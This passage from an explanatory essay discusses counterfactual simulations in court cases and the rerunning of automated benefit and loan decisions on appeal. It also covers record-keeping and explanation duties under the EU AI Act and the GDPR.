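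Courts already consider counterfactuals, which are often vague. A lawyer may argue that a "reasonable" driver would have stopped in time without saying how fast that driver would have been going. A simulation requires a specific speed, which the other side can challenge. A simulator could also run many versions of reasonable driving and show how many avoid the accident. Jurors may find this easier to follow than an expert's description.

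Courts could also check part of the simulation. Kirfel and colleagues suggest reconstructing the scene from all the cameras but one, then comparing the result with the footage from the camera left out. Skid marks and debris provide further checks. However, these tests only show whether the reconstruction matches what happened. The counterfactual part could still be wrong even if the simulation passes them all, because no footage exists of events that didn't happen.

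Choosing what to change is a harder problem. In the paper's example, a car going 40 miles per hour hits a pedestrian. One simulation slows the car to 25, and another has the pedestrian look towards the car. Either change might have prevented the accident. The driver's lawyer will show the simulation where the pedestrian looks, the pedestrian's lawyer will show the one where the car is slower, and both may be accurate. To decide who was at fault, the court still has to use traffic law and common sense to determine what each person should have done.

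Kirfel and colleagues also worry that people will believe a realistic video simply because they can see it. A simulator has to invent whatever the evidence leaves open, and it may fill the gaps with stereotypes, such as that teenagers are careless. They recommend featureless figures instead of lifelike ones, several simulations with their likelihoods instead of one, and alternatives that were realistic for the people involved. Both sides should have equal access to the model and be able to run each other's simulations with their own assumptions.

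That last proposal seems the most valuable because it shows which assumption the result depends on. It would have helped in Santa Monica, where an opponent could have started the comparison half a minute earlier. It may not help someone who can't afford an expert to run the model.

Counterfactuals also can't fully explain how people assign blame. Tsirtsis asked participants to judge a human and an AI that shared control of a simulated car. The participants' judgements depended partly on what would have happened if the human or the AI had acted differently, but also on how unexpected each action was and how much each had actually contributed to the result. A juror may therefore hold a driver responsible even when a simulation shows that the crash would have happened anyway.

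### Appealing a loan or benefit decision

Most appeals don't need a simulated world. Suppose an office uses a program to decide housing benefit claims, and the program rejects one because the applicant's monthly income of €2,150 is over the €2,000 limit. The applicant points out that €300 of this was a one-off repayment from a friend. The office can rerun the same version of the program with an income of €1,850. If the program now approves the claim, the office has shown that the error caused the rejection, without having to make assumptions about hidden circumstances.

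What would have happened to the applicant next is a very different question. For example, would they have kept their flat if they had received the benefit? The office may have to consider this if the applicant asks for compensation, but the answer depends on the landlord, the applicant's job and much else that isn't in any record. Simulating someone's later life has all the problems of the example of the customer and the phone call, over a much longer period. The result shouldn't affect whether the applicant was entitled to the money.

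When a bank rejects a loan application, rerunning the decision with corrected data shows whether the bank's rule would have approved it, but not whether the applicant would have repaid. Lenders easily confuse these two questions. The bank can't reliably answer the second from its own records, because they show repayment only for people who got loans, and these people may differ from those it rejected.

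A rerun can also mislead applicants about what to do next. Tsirtsis points out that people confuse the reason for a past rejection with advice on getting a different decision in future. The rule may approve the loan when the program lowers the applicant's debt by €5,000 and changes nothing else. But an applicant who pays off that debt from savings may still be rejected, because the rule may count savings too. The bank may also have changed the rule by then, so the advice is useful only if the bank commits to honoring it.

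If a language model made the decision, the office should run the original and the corrected record several times each. Suppose the model rejects the original record in six runs out of ten and the corrected one in none. The error made rejection more likely, but the applicant might still have received the benefit on another day with the same wrong data. That inconsistency is a good reason to complain about the system, regardless of the outcome of this claim.

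### Records and explanations under EU law

An office cannot replay a past decision if it has deleted the evidence. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. Other articles require companies to keep them for at least six months. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits.

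As of December 2026, these duties don't apply yet, because they are in the same postponed part of the Act as Article 14. Once they do, an ordinary log may satisfy Article 12 without making a replay possible, since the article doesn't mention snapshots, model versions or random draws. An appeal may also come more than six months after the decision.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects them and that they believe harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The article is in a different chapter, which had the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. But the rules that define high-risk systems are in the postponed part, so it is doubtful whether anyone can rely on Article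 86 before December 2027.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018 and is more useful for now. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not cover decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. When the exception is based on a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person get a human involved, give their point of view and contest the decision.

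Article 15 of the GDPR adds a right to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a customer in Austria who couldn't get a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that a complicated formula isn't a sufficient explanation. It suggested that the company could tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. The company can work this out by rerunning the rule with different data.

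No EU law requires a company to simulate what would have happened in the world, and that seems right, because such simulations depend so much on assumptions that no one can test. A company that wants to be able to rerun its decisions has to save more than the law requires. For an agent like the shop's, this includes a snapshot, which may contain other customers' data. The GDPR doesn't allow companies to keep personal data for longer than they need it, so the shop should save only the records the decision relied on and delete them once the time for complaints has passed.
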